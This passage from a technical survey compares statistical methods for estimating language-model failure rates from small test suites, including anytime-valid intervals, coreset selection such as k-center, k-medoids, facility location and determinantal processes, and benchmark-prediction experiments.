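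The other 2.5 percent of the permitted error covers the difference between the pool and the deployment distribution P, assuming the pool is a random sample from P. This widens the interval by an amount that depends only on the size of the pool, so testing more prompts from the pool does not reduce it. A pool of 68,221 prompts adds 0.6 points on each side, and a pool of 10,000 adds 1.5 points.

The experiments used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to help evaluate models about ten times as large on three classification benchmarks. Selection favoured prompts where the large model was confident but the small one gave a different answer. Every prompt's chance of being selected was at least 40 percent of its chance under uniform sampling. The table gives the median number of labels needed for an interval 5 points wide.

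| Benchmark | Standard betting intervals, random sampling | CELEUS, random sampling, no surrogate | Full CELEUS | Saving, full against standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 | 54% |
| MMLU | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 | 60% |
| AG News | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 | 62% |

More than half of each saving came from a better way of using randomly chosen prompts, without a surrogate or non-random selection. Adding both reduced the number of labels by a further 18 to 37 percent. These savings, too, are in grading rather than in running the large model, because the method needs that model's outputs for the whole pool to choose the next prompt.

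Anytime-valid intervals still require many more labels than ordinary intervals with a sample size fixed in advance. On SST-2, where the Mixtral model had an error rate of about 10 percent, CELEUS needed a median of 2,422 labels with Llama-3-8B as the surrogate. An ordinary interval of the same width would need about 570 random tests by the normal approximation. An evaluator who can commit to a sample size, and expects enough failures for that approximation to hold, should probably use the ordinary interval.

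### How a learned partition loses coverage

An appendix to *CELEUS* tests Cer-Eval with embeddings that contain no information about risk. Every prompt in the simulated pool belongs to a hidden group, and the groups' failure rates are evenly spaced from 10 to 90 percent. The embeddings are generated independently of both the group and the score. The test adds no other difficulties, since the prompts are independent random draws and the scores are 0 or 1.

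Cer-Eval finds groups even here. Suppose half of the graded prompts failed. The nearest-neighbour classifier puts ungraded prompts close to a failure in one group and those close to a success in the other. Nearly all the graded prompts in the first group failed and nearly all those in the second succeeded, so both groups appear to have almost no noise. But about half of the ungraded prompts in each group fail, which is as noisy as a 0-or-1 score can be. The algorithm also tries several numbers of groups and keeps the one with the smallest calculated error, which favours the partition that best fits the noise. It therefore reports a narrow interval and stops too early.

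The simulation ran 50 repetitions of 1,000 trials, each on a new pool, and stopped when the interval was 5 points wide. The intervals were supposed to miss the true rate at most 5 percent of the time.

| Method | Share of intervals that missed |
|---|---|
| Cer-Eval | 16.1% |
| Standard betting intervals | 3.0% |
| CELEUS, no surrogate | 3.0% |
| CELEUS | 2.1% |

Full CELEUS had an advantage in this test because its surrogate scores were noisy versions of the hidden failure rates. The version without a surrogate lacked this advantage but still kept its coverage. The result doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' theorem, because it assumes a partition that doesn't depend on the scores.

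The failure is easy to miss. An embedding may group prompts well by topic without predicting which ones will make a model misbehave, and the graded scores will seem to confirm the groups either way. Evaluators can safely form groups from labels, an older model's results or a surrogate's answers, because they can fix those groups before grading any of the new model's answers.

An evaluator can learn the groups from the new model by using one batch of tests to form them and a fresh batch to estimate the failure rate. If the evaluator uses 50 of 200 tests to form the groups and discards their scores, stratifying the remaining 150 must cut the variance by a quarter to match a simple random sample of 200. In the four-group example, the true groups with ideal allocation cut it by only 28 percent.

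## What do coreset methods guarantee?

Cer-Eval's intervals failed because the algorithm formed its groups from the scores. Coreset methods avoid this problem by choosing the suite from the prompts' features, before the model has answered any prompts. But most use no random selection, so any conclusion about untested prompts depends on an assumption about f.

*Determinantal Point Processes for Coresets* (Tremblay, Barthelmé and Amblard, 2018) defines a coreset as a small weighted sample on which a cost function has nearly the same value as on the full data. For an evaluator, the cost is the failure rate. No method can guarantee a small relative error for every possible f. *Data-Efficient Learning via Clustering-Based Sensitivity Sampling* (Axiotis, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard counterexample, in which one item chosen at random has a loss of 1 and all the others have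 a loss of 0. If one prompt chosen at random from a pool of 10,000 fails and the rest pass, a suite of 200 has a 98 percent chance of missing it, however the evaluator picks the suite.

The usual assumption is that similar prompts have similar failure rates. More precisely, f is *Lipschitz* if it changes by at most L per unit of distance:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · dist(x, x′).

The distance is typically between the prompts' embeddings. If L is 0.5 and two prompts are 0.2 apart, their failure rates differ by at most 10 percentage points.

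### Limiting the largest distance

*k-center* selection, where k is the number of prompts selected (here n), minimises the covering radius r, the largest distance from any pool prompt to its nearest prompt in the suite. If the evaluator predicts that each untested prompt fails as often as its nearest tested prompt, the error is at most L · r at every prompt in the pool.

That bound assumes the evaluator knows f exactly at the tested prompts. A single 0-or-1 score has a standard deviation of up to 0.5, so reducing the standard error of a prompt's average score to 0.1 can take 25 answers. A budget of 200 answers would then cover only eight prompts.

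Finding the smallest possible radius is computationally hard, but a greedy method called *farthest-first traversal* comes close:

1. Start with any prompt.
2. Calculate the distance from every pool prompt to its nearest prompt in the suite.
3. Add the prompt for which this distance is largest, and return to step 2 until the suite is full.

The greedy suite's radius is at most twice the smallest possible for a suite of n prompts. Suppose this radius is r. The suite's n prompts and the prompt farthest from them are all at least r apart. In any other suite of n prompts, two of these n + 1 prompts must share a nearest prompt, and at least one of the two is r/2 or more away from it, so no suite of that size can have a radius below r/2. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor below 2 unless P = NP.

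### Limiting the average distance

*k-medoids* selection minimises the average distance from the pool's prompts to their nearest prompts in the suite. Each tested prompt then gets a weight wⱼ equal to the share of the pool for which it is the nearest. Replacing each prompt's failure rate with that of its nearest tested prompt changes the average by at most L times the average distance:

|(1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) − Σ wⱼ f(xⱼ)| ≤ L · (average distance).

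For other weights, the *Wasserstein distance* replaces the average distance. Imagine the pool as 10,000 small piles of earth that must be moved until each tested prompt holds its assigned weight. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible average distance the earth travels. It equals the largest gap between the two averages over all functions with L = 1, so the bound is the best possible for someone who knows only L. *Low-Budget Active Learning through Entropic Optimal Transport* (Hajal, Besançon and Malick, 2026) proves that k-medoids minimises the Wasserstein distance when the weights can be chosen freely.

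Noise in the answers adds to this error. In Miller's example, f is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the model answers each prompt once. Even a suite that matched the pool perfectly would then give an estimate with only a third less variance than a random suite would.

### Maximising the total similarity

*Facility location* uses similarities instead of distances. The name comes from the problem of deciding where to open shops so that every customer has a good one nearby. The evaluator looks for the suite S that maximises

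F(S) = Σᵢ max wᵢⱼ, with the maximum over the prompts j in S and the sum over the whole pool,

where wᵢⱼ is the similarity between prompts i and j, and is never negative. If the similarity is a constant minus the distance, this is the same problem as k-medoids. Evaluators often use a similarity that falls towards zero at long distances, so a very distant outlier has even less influence on the choice than under k-medoids.

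F is *submodular*, meaning it has diminishing returns. Adding a prompt to a large suite never raises F by more than adding it to a smaller suite within the large one. *A brief note on submodular optimization* (2025) gives a proof. A new prompt improves the match for a pool prompt only if it is more similar to that pool prompt than anything already in the suite, and the best existing match never gets worse as the suite grows.

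Because F is submodular, a greedy method that adds the prompt that raises F most at each of n steps reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or 63 percent, of the best possible F for n prompts. *An Experimental Design Framework for Label-Efficient Supervised Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2024) credits this result to Nemhauser and colleagues in 1978. At any step, adding all n prompts of the best suite would close the gap between the current F and the best F, so at least one of those prompts would close at least 1/n of the gap by itself. Each greedy step therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/n of the gap. After n steps, at most (1 − 1/n)ⁿ of the initial gap remains, which is less than 1/e, or 37 percent.

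### Ten prompts on a line

An invented pool contains ten prompts, with values of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 11, 12, 12, 13 and 30 on a single feature. The prompt at 30 is garbled text, unlike the rest. The evaluator can test two prompts. For facility location, the evaluator sets the similarity between two prompts to 1 minus a tenth of the distance between them, or to zero if they are more than 10 apart.

| Best suite | Chosen by | Largest distance | Average distance | Total similarity |
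|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 30 | k-center | 9 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 2 and 12 | k-medoids, facility location | 18 | 2.6 | 8.2 |

k-center has to test the outlier, because any suite without it has a radius of at least 17. The other two methods choose a typical prompt from each cluster.

If only the garbled prompt fails, the true failure rate is 10 percent. The suite of 2 and 12 gives an estimate of zero. The k-center suite gives 50 percent if the evaluator weights its prompts equally, and 10 percent if the evaluator weights each prompt by the share of the pool nearest to it (0.9 and 0.1). The weights also affect the guarantee, since the k-center suite's Wasserstein distance is 4.2 with these weights and 8.2 with equal ones.

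The greedy algorithms do better in this example than they guarantee. Starting from the prompt at 2, farthest-first traversal adds the prompt at 30 and gets a radius of 11, compared with the best possible radius of 9. Greedy facility location picks the prompt at 4 and then the one at 12, for a total similarity of 7.8, which is 95 percent of the best possible.

Approximating the objective can also change which prompts look typical. Exact Wasserstein distances are slow to compute for large pools, so researchers often use a smoothed version. Hajal and colleagues consider a pool with two equal clusters and one outlier halfway between them. With a budget of two, minimizing the exact distance selects one prompt from each cluster, but with enough smoothing, the outlier alone scores better. This happens because smoothing spreads each tested prompt's weight over the whole pool, which favors prompts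 near the middle. Adding a correction term, which turns the smoothed distance into the *Sinkhorn divergence*, restores the choice of one prompt from each cluster.

### Determinantal point processes

A *determinantal point process* (DPP) is a probability distribution over suites that favours variety. The probability of a suite S is proportional to det(K_S), where K_S is the matrix of kernel similarities among its prompts. For two prompts with similarity ρ, the determinant is 1 − ρ², which is 0.19 for close paraphrases (ρ = 0.9) and 0.91 for loosely related prompts (ρ = 0.3). A DPP therefore rarely selects near-duplicates together.

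An evaluator can draw a suite at random from this distribution, and Tremblay and colleagues prove that such samples can have the coreset property. The evaluator can instead look for a suite with a large determinant by repeatedly adding the prompt that raises log det(K_S) most. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (Yao, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses this method, among others, to select prompts from 35 language-model benchmarks.

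Adding a prompt multiplies the determinant by that prompt's remaining variance under a noise-free Gaussian process. Greedy log-determinant selection therefore always picks the prompt with the largest remaining variance, which is the same rule described earlier.

The link to D-optimality is just as close. If the rows of a matrix Φ are the suite's feature vectors, then K_S = ΦΦᵀ, while n times the information matrix M is ΦᵀΦ. A standard identity for determinants gives

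det(I + K_S/σ²) = det(I + nM/σ²).

A Bayesian D-optimal design maximises the right-hand side when the prior covariance of β is the identity matrix. The logarithm of the left-hand side is submodular and never falls when the suite grows, so the greedy algorithm again reaches 63 percent of the best value. This guarantee does not apply to the plain log det(K_S), which can fall when a near-duplicate is added.

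Like other D-optimal designs, these suites favour unusual prompts, because the determinant does not depend on how many pool prompts resemble each tested one. In the ten-prompt example, an evaluator who starts at 2 and uses a kernel that decreases with distance would test the garbled prompt next.

### Matching the pool's average features

A kernel k corresponds to a feature map φ, possibly with infinitely many features, such that k(x, x′) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x′). Let μ be the average of φ over the pool and μ_S its average over the suite. The distance ‖μ − μ_S‖ is the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD. If f(x) = φ(x)ᵀβ for some β, the pool and suite averages of f differ by βᵀ(μ − μ_S), and therefore

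|pool average − suite average| ≤ ‖β‖ · MMD.

The length of β plays the same role as L in the Lipschitz bounds. It is large when f changes sharply between prompts that are similar under the kernel.

When the features are group labels, μ is the list of the groups' shares. In the four-group example, testing 140, 40, 18 and 2 prompts matches the shares exactly, so the MMD is zero. Proportional allocation is therefore the simplest case of matching a pool's average features. With 50 tests per group, the MMD is 0.54 and ‖β‖ is 0.42, so the bound on the error is 22 percentage points. The actual error is 11 points, because the plain average of the four failure rates is 14 percent and the true rate is 3 percent.

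For richer kernels, *kernel herding* builds the suite one prompt at a time. After t prompts, it picks the x that maximises

(1/N) Σ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/(t + 1)) Σ k(x, xⱼ),

with the first sum over the pool and the second over the suite so far. The first term favours prompts that resemble much of the pool, and the second penalises those that resemble earlier choices.

Chen, Welling and Smola (2012), in *Super-Samples from Kernel Herding*, proved that under a certain condition the MMD of n herded prompts falls in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for random sampling. At that rate, and with similar constants, 200 herded prompts would match tens of thousands of random ones. But Bach, Lacoste-Julien and Obozinski (2012), in *On the Equivalence between Herding and Conditional Gradient Algorithms*, showed that the condition never holds for a continuous distribution of inputs and a kernel with infinitely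 many features, such as the Gaussian kernel, so the guaranteed rate is 1/√n, the same as for random sampling. A finite pool meets the condition, but if its prompts are all very different from one another, the faster bound becomes useful only when the suite is about as large as the pool.

Kernel thinning gives a better guarantee for such kernels. The algorithm repeatedly splits the pool into two well-matched halves, using weighted random choices, and then refines the best resulting subset. Dwivedi and Mackey (2021), in *Kernel Thinning*, prove that it can reduce N random draws to √N points while keeping the MMD near 1/√N, apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the dimension. At that rate, 200 prompts could represent a pool of 40,000 nearly as well as the pool represents deployment.

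Those constants matter for text embeddings. Dwivedi and Mackey cite a lower bound for a broad class of kernels. For some pools of prompts with d embedding features, every suite of n prompts has an MMD of at least the order of the smaller of √d/n and 1/√n. With 200 prompts and 1,000 features, 1/√n is smaller, so no selection method can improve on random sampling by more than a constant factor on such a pool.

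### How smooth is the behaviour?

The evaluator needs L to turn a distance into a bound on failure rates, but the graded answers can't provide an upper limit for L. Even without noise, the slope between two tested prompts gives only a lower limit.

Suppose that each prompt either always fails or never does, and that the closest two prompts with different results are a distance Δ apart. Then L is at least 1/Δ, so the k-center bound L · r is below 1 only if r is less than Δ. When r is that small, every prompt has the same result as its nearest tested prompt. The bound is therefore uninformative unless the suite is already good enough to predict the result of every prompt in the pool.

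Equilbey (2026), in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, makes this argument about *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), in which Sener and Savarese used a covering-radius bound to justify k-center selection of training images. Their bound concerns a classifier trained on the selected images, so it needs extra assumptions, including zero loss on those images. Equilbey measured how many images it takes to get below Δ in two pools of handwritten digits, using eight different distances for the second:

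| Pool | Greedy k-center, largest distance below Δ | Greedy k-medoids, average distance below Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Digits (1,297 images) | 54% of the pool | 7% |
| MNIST (2,000 images) | 88–93% | 21–36% |

Getting below Δ is necessary for a useful bound but not sufficient. Equilbey's experiments on these pools selected at most 148 images, and none of the bounds that an evaluator could compute without labelling the whole pool ruled out the worst possible loss.

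A language model's failure rate f may vary more smoothly than digit labels because it can take values between 0 and 1. But if a jailbreak phrase raises the failure rate from 1 to 90 percent and moves the embedding by only 0.05, the Lipschitz constant L is at least 17.8, and a k-center bound is uninformative unless the radius is below 0.056.

For most pairs of inputs, the difference in loss may be much smaller relative to distance than it is for the worst pair. Axiotis and colleagues divided the difference in loss between each MNIST image and its cluster's centre by the squared distance between them. The 99th percentile of this ratio was nine times the 60th. They also clustered translation examples using BERT, a small text-embedding model. On average, a larger model's loss on an example was much closer to its loss on the cluster's centre than to its loss on a random example. This supports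 using embeddings to estimate average loss, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate for any particular prompt.

Random sampling can make the estimate of an average less sensitive to L. The algorithm of Axiotis and colleagues first runs the model on the centres of k clusters. It then draws about 1/ε² further items at random, favouring those that are far from their centre or whose centre has a high loss, and weights them to correct for the unequal chances. With constant probability, the error is at most

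ε · (average loss + 2λ · average clustering cost),

where λ is their version of L and the clustering cost is a power of the distance to the nearest centre. Drawing more items reduces ε and hence the whole error, even if the clusters stay the same. With a k-medoids suite, more answers from the same prompts leave the L · (average distance) term unchanged.

### The cost of dimension

The *covering number* of a set is the smallest number of points needed so that everything in the set is within a given distance of at least one of them. Suppose each feature ranges from 0 to 1, and the evaluator wants every possible prompt to be within 0.1 of a tested prompt on each feature. With one feature, this takes five tests, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. With two features, it takes a 5-by-5 grid of tests, and with ten, 5¹⁰ tests, or about 9.8 million.

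In ten dimensions, 200 tests can't reduce the covering radius much. If distance means the largest difference on any feature, reversing the calculation gives a lower bound of 0.29 on the radius, while a single test at the centre of the cube already achieves 0.5. Doubling the number of tests lowers the bound by only 7 percent.

The average distance is hardly better. For a pool spread evenly over the cube, it is at least 0.27 with 200 tests, so with L = 1 a k-medoids suite guarantees the average failure rate to within 27 percentage points at best, before noise. For a random suite of 200, Hoeffding's inequality gives 9.6 points with 95 percent confidence, including noise and without assuming smoothness. Doubling the random suite narrows this by 29 percent in any number of dimensions. Random sampling therefore gives the better guarantee about the average here, although the k-medoids suite's actual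 error could be far smaller than its guarantee, because overestimates in some clusters cancel underestimates in others.

Defenders of coresets can reply that the embeddings of real prompts don't fill a cube. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) defines the *intrinsic dimension* of a set of embeddings as the smallest number of dimensions needed to represent the set's structure without losing much information. If the embeddings lie near a curved surface of low dimension, the covering number grows with the dimension of that surface, not with the number of coordinates in each embedding.

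*Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) estimates the intrinsic dimension of the embeddings of 3,000 variations of a biomedical text, all written by a language model. Each embedding is a list of 768 numbers. When a small Llama model wrote the variations, the estimates ranged from 4 to 32, depending on the temperature.

These numbers are far below 768, but covering could still take too many tests. In a cube, the 0.1 grid takes 625 tests in 4 dimensions and about 2 × 10²² in 32. The measurements also describe variations of single texts, and a deployment pool with thousands of unrelated requests may well have a higher dimension. The estimates are uncertain too: *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) reports that they are sensitive to the choice of embedding, and that common estimators rely on different assumptions about the data. A low intrinsic dimension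 reduces the number of tests needed to have a tested prompt near every other prompt, but it doesn't make f any smoother.

### From the objective to the failure rate

Farthest-first traversal's factor of 2 also applies to the error bound, because L · r is proportional to the radius. Facility location's 63 percent guarantee doesn't, because it applies to similarity rather than distance. For example, if the best suite has an average similarity of 0.9 to the pool, the greedy algorithm guarantees at least 0.57. If similarity is 1 minus distance, the average distance could be 0.43 instead of 0.1, which would make the error bound more than four times as large.

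The 63 percent guarantee is useless with some similarity measures. If every pair of prompts in the pool has a similarity of at least 0.7, any single prompt already achieves at least 70 percent of the largest possible total. Yao and colleagues had a version of this problem with text embeddings, where the first few selections captured nearly all of the attainable F. They solved it by keeping only each prompt's highest similarities and setting the rest to zero. They chose how many to keep by checking how well the resulting suites reproduced the scores of models already run on the full benchmarks. Of the methods they compared, facility location came closest to the full-benchmark scores, but this is an empirical result that doesn't follow from the greedy guarantee.

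A deterministic coreset also has no sampling-based confidence interval, because the method would pick the same prompts every time. Starting farthest-first traversal from a random prompt barely helps. In a pool of 10,000, some prompts may enter the suite only if they are the starting prompt, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Under inverse-probability weighting, one failure on such a prompt would add 100 percentage points to the estimate. The evaluator can still calculate an interval from the randomness in the answers, but that interval is for the weighted average of f over the tested prompts, not over the pool. In the ten-prompt example, running the prompts at 2 and 12 a thousand times each would give a very narrow interval around zero, although the pool's failure rate is 10 percent.

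## Do selected suites beat a random sample of the same size?

A coreset chosen without randomness has no sampling-based interval, so researchers test these methods where the right answer is already known. They take a benchmark that many models have answered in full and divide the models into *source models* and *target models*. The method can use the source models' scores on every prompt, but the target models' scores only on the suite. The researchers then compare its estimate for each target model with that model's actual score on the whole benchmark.

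Most of these experiments therefore test whether a suite recovers a benchmark score, not whether it predicts behaviour in deployment.

Each method also has two parts, a rule for choosing prompts and an estimator that turns their scores into an estimate for the whole benchmark. A good estimator can make a poor choice of prompts look good, so the most informative comparisons keep the estimator fixed and change only the prompts. In these comparisons, the estimator usually matters more than the choice of prompts.

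### Random prompts with a better estimator

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with full results for at least 84 models on each. In their first experiment, a random three quarters of the models served as sources and the rest as targets. In the second, the sources were the weakest half of the models and the targets were the strongest 30 percent, as when a developer evaluates a model that is better than all earlier ones. The methods could use 50 prompts per target in the main experiments, and 100 or 200 in further runs. The table gives the average error in percentage points for some of the methods.

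| Prompts and estimator | Similar targets, 50 prompts | Similar targets, 200 | Stronger targets, 50 | Stronger targets, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, plain average | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random, regression | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random suites, regression | 2.7 | 1.4 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Random, augmented estimator | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| k-medoids, weighted average | 4.9 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
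| k-medoids, regression | 3.6 | 4.1 | 13.4 | 11.2 |

The regression learns from the source models how scores on the suite relate to the score on the full benchmark, then applies that relationship to the target. With similar targets and 50 random prompts, it cut the error by 37 percent on average across the benchmarks. Choosing the prompts more carefully added little. Picking the best of 10,000 random suites lowered the error only from 2.9 to 2.7 points, and k-medoids suites did worse than random ones with either estimator.

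When the target models were stronger than the source models, the regression's error was about three times that of a plain average. Most of this error must be bias, because quadrupling the number of prompts barely reduced it. The bias probably arises because the regression's coefficients are fitted only to weaker models. Zhang and colleagues also use ridge regression, which pulls estimates towards the source models' average score and so will tend to underestimate a model that is better than all of them.

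The augmented estimator did better. Like the version that Wu and colleagues use, it corrects a set of predictions with the scores on the tested prompts. Here, a regression fitted to the target's own answers predicts its score on each prompt from the source models' scores on the same prompt. With stronger targets, the estimator beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, with a mean improvement of 12.6 percent.

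The size of the improvement depends on the correlation ρ between the predicted and actual scores. The variance falls by up to a fraction

ρ² / (1 + n/N).

When the suite is a small part of the benchmark, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by a quarter and the error by 13 percent, and a correlation of 0.7 reduces the error by 29 percent. These reductions are close to those Zhang and colleagues measured for stronger targets (12.6 percent) and similar targets (30.4 percent). With 200 prompts and stronger targets, the improvement was only 2.3 percent. Testing more prompts can reduce the error more than using a better estimator. For stronger targets, a plain average over 100 random prompts had an error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for the augmented estimator with 50 prompts.

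### Prompts on which models disagree

Other ways of choosing prompts have done better than k-medoids. *DISCO* (Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues, 2025) chooses the multiple-choice questions on which the source models disagree most. It measures disagreement by taking, for each answer option, the highest probability that any source model gives it, and averaging these maxima over the options. A question with four options scores 0.25 if every model is certain of the same answer, and 1 if each option has a model that is certain of it.

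The idea is that a question that every model answers in the same way gives no information about how the models differ. A plain average over the most contested questions would be a poor estimate of the benchmark score, so DISCO feeds the target's answers to a random forest (a predictor that averages many decision trees), which has learned from the source models to predict the full score. The experiment used 424 models from a public leaderboard, with models published before 13 January 2024 as sources and later ones as targets. With 100 prompts, the average errors in percentage points were:

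| Prompts and estimator | MMLU | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, plain average | 3.45 | 2.85 | 3.60 | 2.61 |
| Random, random forest | 1.81 | 1.36 | 1.29 | 1.72 |
| Most disagreement, random forest | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.47 |

Choosing the prompts by disagreement helped on all four benchmarks, but 69 to 89 percent of the total improvement came from replacing the plain average with the random forest.

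The large errors that Zhang and colleagues found with stronger targets do not appear here, even though the targets are newer than the sources. Rubinstein and colleagues argue that splitting models by date reflects real use, while splitting them by performance is an artificial stress test. But DISCO ranked the targets almost equally well with a date split and a random split (rank correlations of 0.987 and 0.986), which suggests that the newer models in this collection behaved much like the older ones. A model that is a large step forward may behave differently.

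DISCO also needs many source models. On MMLU, its rank correlation was 0.987 with 382 source models and 0.969 with 100. With 30 it was only 0.844, lower than the 0.916 from a plain average over random prompts, which needs no source models. Because DISCO requires the probabilities that models assign to fixed answer options, it cannot be applied directly to open-ended answers such as refusals.

#### Earlier and later methods

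*tinyBenchmarks* (2024) popularised evaluating models on about 100 questions per benchmark. It used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. One version clustered questions by their estimated parameters and tested models on one question from each cluster. When Rubinstein and colleagues reran this version, its questions gave larger errors than random ones with the same estimator on all four benchmarks. On ARC, the error was 4.55 points, compared with 2.22 for random questions. Clustering questions by which source models had answered them correctly beat random choice on three of the four benchmarks.

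A more recent method, EssenceBench, uses a genetic algorithm to search for suites that best reproduce the full scores of past models. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that with 200 prompts it had an error of 1.11 on MMLU, compared with 1.91 for random suites. Its advantage on HellaSwag was smaller, with an error of 1.06 compared with 1.20.

The same experiments show that selection can do badly when it scores each prompt separately. Two measures borrowed from methods for selecting training data, perplexity (how improbable a text is according to a language model) and the size of the training gradient, gave errors above 8 on MMLU with 200 prompts. Choosing the prompts that score highest on such a measure can fill a suite with prompts of one kind.

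### Choosing prompts by their text

No source models have been scored on a new pool of prompts, so the evaluator has to choose prompts from their text alone. Yao and colleagues tested this approach on 61,498 prompts from 35 benchmarks, covering tool use, coding, instruction following, knowledge and mathematics. The 18 target models included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The text methods used embeddings of each prompt together with its reference answer or grading tests. They did not use the models' scores directly to choose prompts, although facility location used some of the scores to tune its similarity setting.

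The errors below are fractions of the true score. *Capability error* is the average error in the five capability scores, and *overall error* is the error in the score across all benchmarks.

| Method | Capability error, 80 prompts | Capability error, 200 | Overall error, 80 | Overall error, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.213 | 0.174 | 0.084 | 0.079 |
| Facility location | 0.141 | 0.113 | 0.050 | 0.053 |
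| k-center | 0.290 | 0.150 | 0.139 | 0.106 |
| Determinantal process, covariance kernel | 0.266 | 0.159 | 0.077 | 0.075 |
| Determinantal process, cosine kernel | 0.405 | 0.395 | 0.129 | 0.118 |
| Hardest prompts | 0.692 | 0.684 | 0.693 | 0.678 |

Facility location was the best of these methods in every column. With 200 prompts, its capability error of 0.113 means missing a true score of 60 by about 7 points, compared with about 10 points for random choice. The other methods that aim for variety did not reliably beat random choice. With 80 prompts, k-center and both determinantal processes had larger capability errors than random choice.

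Overall error can be small even when capability scores are wrong. Suppose a model scores 50 percent on each of the five capabilities, and a suite gives estimates of 60, 40, 60, 40 and 50. The errors cancel, so the overall estimate is exactly right, but the capability error is 0.16. In the experiment, one version of the determinantal process had the lowest overall error of any method with 200 prompts, at 0.048, but its capability error of 0.202 was worse than that of random choice. An evaluator who wants the failure rate in each group of prompts should therefore not choose a method by its overall error.

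#### The effect of separating the benchmarks

The setup of this comparison somewhat favored facility location. Yao and colleagues set the similarity between prompts from different benchmarks to zero, so that the suite could not concentrate on a few benchmarks. Their overall score also weights every benchmark equally, regardless of how many prompts it has, and leaves out any benchmark with no tested prompts.

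A random draw from the pooled prompts is a poor fit for this target. MMLU-Pro supplies 12,032 of the prompts, about a fifth of the pool, while a benchmark with 30 questions has only a 9 percent chance of contributing any prompt to a random suite of 200. This may be why the capability error of random suites fell by only 3 percent between 120 and 200 prompts, whereas pure sampling noise would have fallen by 23 percent.

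An evaluator who knows which benchmark each prompt comes from can stratify a random sample by benchmark without adding prompts. The published comparison doesn't include a stratified sample, so it doesn't show how much of facility location's advantage comes from choosing good prompts within each benchmark. Yao and colleagues also tested a version of facility location without the separation, and it clearly beat random choice too. However, that version still favours suites that cover different kinds of text, and therefore different benchmarks.

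Results from a single benchmark are less encouraging. *CoT-Core* (2026) compares random MMLU questions with questions chosen by clustering their text embeddings. With 1 percent of the questions, the error was 2.07 points for random choice and 2.20 for clustering. With 20 percent, the error fell to 0.56 points for random choice but only to 1.92 for clustering. Clustering's error can stay high if the questions nearest the cluster centres are easier or harder than the rest, because adding prompts need not correct that bias.

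### Choosing whole benchmarks

An evaluator who can run only a few benchmarks and wants to predict a model's scores on the others also has to choose a design criterion. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) tests several criteria on 11 tables of models' scores. It predicts scores from the correlations between benchmarks across the source models. For example, if models that do well in college chemistry also tend to do well in high-school chemistry, a model's score on one is a good predictor of its score on the other.

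After the evaluator runs a set of benchmarks A, the scores on the others still have some uncertainty, which a residual covariance matrix S describes. Smola compares four objectives:

- *Entropy* maximises the determinant of the correlation matrix of the selected benchmarks, which is equivalent to minimising the determinant of S. This is a Bayesian form of D-optimality.
- *Explained variance* minimises the trace of S, the sum of the remaining variances. Smola identifies it with A-optimality. Since the quantities with these variances are the predictions themselves, it is also V-optimality with every benchmark given equal weight.
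- *Mutual information* measures how much the selected scores reveal about the unselected ones.
- *Facility location* credits each benchmark with its correlation to the most similar selected benchmark.

Smola calls explained variance and facility location "coverage" objectives, because they score a selection by how well it predicts every benchmark, and calls entropy and mutual information "information" objectives.

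#### Why coverage beat information

At each step, the entropy rule adds the benchmark that those already selected predict worst. That benchmark may be unlike all the others, in which case running it does not help predict them.

Smola illustrates this with an invented set of seven benchmarks. Three are near-duplicate chemistry tests. Two others correlate only weakly with these, a sixth is a slightly noisy average of those two, and the last is an outlier unrelated to the rest. The coverage objectives select a chemistry test and then the average, which together predict everything except the outlier. Entropy also selects a chemistry test first, but then selects the outlier.

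Mutual information has a different fault in that it favours benchmarks that the others predict well, even though these may not be good predictors themselves. In the example, the first selection is the average, and the third is another chemistry test that adds almost nothing to the first chemistry test.

The determinant also gives equal credit for equal proportional reductions in variance. Halving a variance of 0.02 improves it as much as halving a variance of 0.8, although the second reduction removes 40 times as much squared prediction error. The trace reflects that difference because it sums the variances.

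The next table gives the results with five benchmarks selected. R² is the share of the variance in scores on the unselected benchmarks that the predictions explain. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 if they are no better than the source models' averages.

| Score table | Facility location | Explained variance | Entropy | Mutual information | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects (5,452 models) | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.913 | 0.906 | 0.890 |
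| Text-embedding tasks (263 models) | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.746 | 0.767 | 0.744 |
| Nine merged leaderboards (118 models) | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.503 | 0.465 | 0.563 |
| BenchPress (83 models) | 0.053 | −0.085 | −0.300 | −0.059 | 0.120 |

Selecting three, five or ten benchmarks from each of the 11 tables, where possible, gave 32 comparisons. Facility location was significantly better than random selection in 16 of them and significantly better than entropy in 15, and was never significantly worse than either. Explained variance was significantly better than facility location in six, but by no more than 0.005. The comparisons are not independent, since some tables share benchmarks.

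The advantage over random selection was largest when the evaluator could run very few benchmarks. On the text-embedding tasks, facility location beat random selection by 0.157 with one benchmark and by 0.023 with five. MMLU subject scores are so strongly correlated that almost any five subjects predict the rest.

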